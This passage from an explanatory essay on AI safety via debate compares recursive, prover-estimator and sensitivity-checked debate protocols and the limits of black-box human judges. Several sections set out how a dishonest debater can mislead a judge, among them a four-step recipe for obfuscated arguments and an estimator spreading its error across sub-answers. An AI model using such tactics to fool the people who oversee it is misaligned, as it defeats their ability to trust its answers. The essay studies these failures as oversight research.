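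The weaker objection still holds, because polynomials can grow very fast. If a computation that takes the AI system t steps takes a person t¹⁰⁰ steps, then two steps for the system become about 10³⁰ for the person. Even if it takes the person only t³ steps, a million steps become 10¹⁸.

With enough time, a person could follow a neural network's run one multiplication at a time. Confirming every multiplication would show that the network outputs yes, but not that the contract will suit the client. To show that the contract will suit the client, the steps have to be judgments about the contract, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that a chain of such judgments exists.

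Human experts face a similar problem, as Barnes and Christiano pointed out in *Debate update* (2020). Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence rests on concepts and instincts built through experience.

### What the debaters know and the judge doesn't

To study such cases, the 2024 post adds a second oracle, D, which stands for what the debaters know. Both oracles can now return yes, no or "don't know". D can answer every question O can, and some to which O returns "don't know".

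The model assumes that a program can work out any of D's answers by asking O a longer series of questions. For example, D might answer "Will the price formula cause trouble if fuel costs double?" in one step. O would return "don't know" to that question, but could answer hundreds of smaller questions about the formula and past disputes that together lead to the same answer. The model therefore leaves out knowledge like the undiscovered fact about transistors in the vault example, unless people could reach it through such smaller questions.

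The debaters can now argue using D's answers and expand only the one in dispute. Suppose M takes 1,000 steps when it consults D, and deriving each of D's answers from O's takes another 1,000. Writing everything out for a human would take 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 steps. The recursive debate takes 2,000:

1. A writes out the 1,000 steps of M, including D's answers.
2. B names a step where A has supposedly given a false answer.
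3. A writes out the 1,000 steps that derive this one answer from O's.
4. B names a supposedly false step in this second record.
5. V checks that step, with at most one question to O.

The saving grows with the number of levels. With k levels of t steps each, the debaters write out kt steps instead of tᵏ. For three levels of 1,000 steps, that is 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

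The saving depends on B being able to identify the false answer. But A can fill its record with answers to questions that neither debater can answer. If exactly one of 1,000 answers is false and D returns "don't know" for all of them, B can't tell which one to dispute. To be sure of catching A, B would have to make it expand all 1,000 answers, which again takes a million steps.

Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A falsely claims that the number is prime. To support this, A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At most two of these 1,000 claims are false. Both debaters can run a fast primality test, which shows that the number has factors without finding them, so both know that A's argument contains an error. But if B could reliably tell which range contains a factor, it could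 repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until it had factored the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

This is an obfuscated argument. B can pick a range at random, but it has at most a 1 in 500 chance of being right. A then divides that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and B has to guess again.

An honest debater's argument can look much like a dishonest one to a judge. Suppose the honest debater argues that the primality test is reliable, and that the number therefore has factors. The dishonest debater can reply that some step in the proof of the test must be wrong, though it can't find which. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees the opposing debater claim that an error is likely without being able to point to it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct if it is dishonest.

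Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably tell these two particular arguments apart, because a proof about a test looks so different from a list of ranges. Their main evidence came from experiments in which people debated physics problems, such as one about an iceberg, before human judges. Dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question the researchers studied. The method was roughly as follows:

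1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Repeat.

If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten such claims, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The debater will almost certainly have several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

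Honest arguments were also long. One example had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the final claims to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would expose an error. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many errors.

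The 2024 post explores a different remedy, letting B test whether A can answer such questions. B could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of A about the product. If A claims there are no factors, B reveals them. However, A might notice that the number is a test and admit it doesn't know. For some other problems, making up a test with a known solution is as hard as solving the original.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

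In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in June 2025, the second debater no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the question into sub-questions.
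3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-question, taking account of how the earlier ones came out. A random draw turns each probability into a yes or a no, and the aggregator combines these into an answer to the main question.
4. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by a weight for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
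5. Alice picks a sub-question, and they repeat the process. In the last round, a human answer replaces the random draws.

Suppose Bob says 60% and Alice says "too low". Before weighting, she gains 0.4 if the result is yes and loses 0.6 if it is no. If 60% is accurate, she breaks even on average, so she profits only by knowing which way Bob is wrong.

Now suppose Alice claims that a number is prime and divides its possible factors into ten ranges. Both debaters know that exactly one range contains a factor, but neither knows which. Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the first nine draws all come out as "no factor", he can lower that chance to zero for the tenth range, so that all ten draws never come out that way. His probabilities then fit what he knows, and Alice can't exploit them unless she knows which range contains the factor.

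The theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her gains with a bounded amount of extra computation. The proof constructs this Bob with an algorithm that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers at every step. The theorem therefore shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but training may not find him. His size also grows exponentially with the number of sub-questions per round, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

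### Fragile arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose she correctly answers yes to a question whose answer is yes only if ten sub-answers are all yes. Bob says the main answer is certainly no. He gives each sub-answer a 90% chance of being yes, but again makes sure that they never all come out yes together. He is off by 100 percentage points on the main answer but by only 10 on each sub-answer. With 1,000 sub-answers, he would be off by a tenth of a point on each.

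The theorem's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if her argument is stable. The paper's July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original theorem, defines stability with a number ρ. If Bob's probability for every sub-answer is within ε of the truth, his implied probability for the main answer must be within ρε of the truth. An argument with ten necessary parts has ρ = 10.

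If ρ is 4 and Bob is 40 points off about the main answer, he must be at least 10 points off about one of its parts or contradict himself. His error can shrink by at most a factor of four each round. The weight on Alice's reward grows by the same factor, so he gains nothing by spreading his error across the parts.

An honest Bob can still limit what a dishonest Alice gains if her argument is unstable. But requiring stability means that some true answers lose because the only arguments for them are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and combining them by vote. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, though, and a false claim may pass if it isn't, as with the ten safety papers that share one assumption. UK AISI includes how to tell when evidence is independent in its list of open problems in complexity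 theory. It also points out that most real arguments have at least one unstable point, such as the step where somebody decides what the question means.

Another weakness of the guarantee is that it holds only on average over many questions. If Alice is right about 99% of 10,000 contracts, she is wrong about 100, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find them.

Second, it relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Because Bob's best reply may change with Alice's strategy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

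### Checking sensitivity, then sampling

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. The designer fixes an aggregator, the number of sub-questions per round (q), the number of rounds (d) and a limit on sensitivity (ρ). The debate then goes as follows:

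1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She breaks it into q sub-questions and answers them all. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into her answer to the main question, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her sub-answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-question at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that sub-question in the same way.
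5. After d rounds, O answers the last sub-question. Alice wins if her answer matches O's.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. Each of Alice's sub-answers gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of sub-answers that would change the result if reversed together must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that all the sub-answers can have under these rules.

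If n answers must all be yes, reversing any one of them changes the result, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is n. If 66 of 99 answers are yes and the majority decides, 17 yes answers must be reversed to change the result. A weight of 1/17 on each yes is enough. These weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, which is close to the 4 that Li and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority.

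| Alice's 99 sub-answers | Rule | Fewest reversals that change the result | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 yes | All must be yes | 1 | 99 |
| 50 yes | Majority | 1 | 50 |
| 66 yes | Majority | 17 | about 3.9 |
| 99 yes | Majority | 50 | about 2 |

Bob also draws each sub-question with a probability proportional to its weight. In the two-thirds case, he picks one of the 66 yes answers at random, each equally likely.

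Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is wrong. Correct sub-answers would have led the aggregator to the correct answer, so at least one of hers is false. Reversing all her false sub-answers would change the result, so their combined weight is at least 1. The total weight of all her sub-answers is at most ρ because she passed the sensitivity check. Bob therefore picks a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

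If he does, Alice must again defend a false answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the chance that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρᵈ. If she is still defending one, O's answer to the last sub-question shows that it is false.

With three rounds and 99 sub-questions per round, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final questions, or leaves. If ρ is 4, a single debate in Li and colleagues' protocol has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a lie. Repeating the debate 293 times raises that chance to at least 99% and requires 293 human answers. Alice writes 297 sub-answers per debate, or about 87,000 in all. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer, but A would have to write out all 970,299 leaves. With five rounds, the full argument would have about 9.5 billion leaves, while a single debate in Li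 and colleagues' protocol would have at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a lie.

Bob never has to work out which sub-answer is false, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice. She makes 1,000 claims that a range contains no factors, and all of them must be true, so their sensitivity is 1,000 and she fails the check. An honest Alice also loses this way if her proof has 1,000 necessary steps. An honest Alice must also know the correct answer to every sub-question she might face.

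The limit excludes some honest answers about the 400-clause contract. If a good contract needs all 400 clauses to pass, an honest yes has a sensitivity of 400, and Alice loses if she defends it this way with ρ = 4. If only one clause fails, an honest no has a sensitivity of 1 and is easy to defend, because only reversing her answer about that clause would change the result. Doubly-efficient debate suits the contract better because 400 steps are few enough to write out. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

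### A limit for black-box judges

To prove that no protocol can do much better with a black-box judge, Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of questions. The checker can choose each query to O based on earlier answers and can communicate with Alice without limit.

Suppose that every set of sub-answers in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that no two leaves ask the same question. If the checker makes only a few queries, it will usually miss some set of leaves where reversing O's answers would change the correct answer to the main question. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε whichever way O answers, it needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 90% reliability, it needs at least 52 queries.

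The limit counts Bob's queries to O as well as the judge's. In practice, Bob's queries are his predictions of human answers. The limit therefore applies to the total work of Bob and the judge, not only to the human's time. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where V puts at most one question to O but B predicts the answer to every question in the run.

A protocol might avoid the limit by using the inner workings of the black box, as Shamir's proof does, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about the judge might help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

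### The value of a tree that nobody evaluates

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the correct answer is the value of a tree rather than M^O(x). O's answers give the values of the leaves, and the aggregator combines them level by level up to the main question.

Nobody carries out this calculation. In the three-round example, Alice writes down 297 sub-answers and O answers one leaf. The other 970,298 leaves stay unanswered, and Alice may not even have predicted what a human would say about them, since she can rely on quicker methods learned in training. On the constitutive reading, the correct answer would therefore depend on human judgments that nobody makes or even predicts. This is less of a problem for the evidential reading, which still requires a reason to believe that evaluating the tree would lead to the truth.

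Alice also builds the tree as the debate proceeds, and she could break the same question down differently in another debate. If two trees for the same question had different values, the question would have no single correct answer. Definition 3.1 in the paper rules this out by requiring that correct sub-answers lead to the correct answer in every decomposition the aggregator accepts.

### Two reasonable decompositions

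Suppose the question is whether caffeine raises exam scores by more than two points. Nine sound trials have tested this. Six had 100 students each and found a gain of three points, while the other three had 1,000 students each and found no gain.

One way to break the question down is to ask about each trial, "Is it sound, and did it find a gain of more than two points?" and take the majority answer, which is yes, by six to three. Another is to ask only whether each trial is sound, and then average the results of the sound ones, counting every student equally. The average gain is half a point, so the answer is no. The researcher's original plan for the caffeine review combined the trials with a random effects model, which gives small trials more weight than this average does, but never more than large ones. The answer would still be no, because even weighting all the trials equally would produce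 an average of exactly two points.

Both arguments are within a sensitivity limit of 4. Two reversals would change the majority, so the six yes answers have a sensitivity of 6/2 = 3. The average would rise above two points only if all three large trials were unsound, so the argument about the average has a sensitivity of 1.

If the aggregator accepted both decompositions, Alice could argue for yes in one debate and no in another, with all nine of her sub-answers true each time. Whichever one Bob picked, O would confirm it, and Alice would win both debates. The proof that Bob catches a lie fails here because it assumes that a wrong main answer requires a wrong sub-answer.

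To satisfy Definition 3.1, the aggregator must reject at least one of the two decompositions. Statisticians would usually reject the vote, because it ignores the size of the trials. There is no such standard way to choose between a six-week and a twelve-week minimum, which led to opposite answers in the earlier caffeine example. The aggregator could reject both decompositions, since the definition allows it to reject good ones, but Alice would then lose whichever answer she gave.

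Checking that an aggregator meets the requirement may be harder than Li and colleagues want, because a careful person might approve either caffeine argument after seeing only that one. The conflict appears only when someone compares the two arguments, and an aggregator may accept far too many decompositions for anyone to compare them all.

A designer could instead make the choice of method another sub-question, such as "Is it better to count these trials than to average them?" This adds at most 1 to the sensitivity, so the argument from the vote would still pass with a limit of 4. Bob could then draw that sub-question, and O would eventually have to answer it. But if competent judges are evenly divided about the method, the protocol has no stable answer to enforce.

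UK AISI acknowledges a similar gap in prover-estimator debate. The theorems give no guarantee where no perfect answer exists, so the debate "could output anything". The institute suggests looking for a proof that the debate at least returns the AI system's honest best guess. In its first attempt at a definition, the system is honest, roughly, if no small computation using the system's own abilities could tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. This definition depends on what the system is able to know, not on what M outputs.
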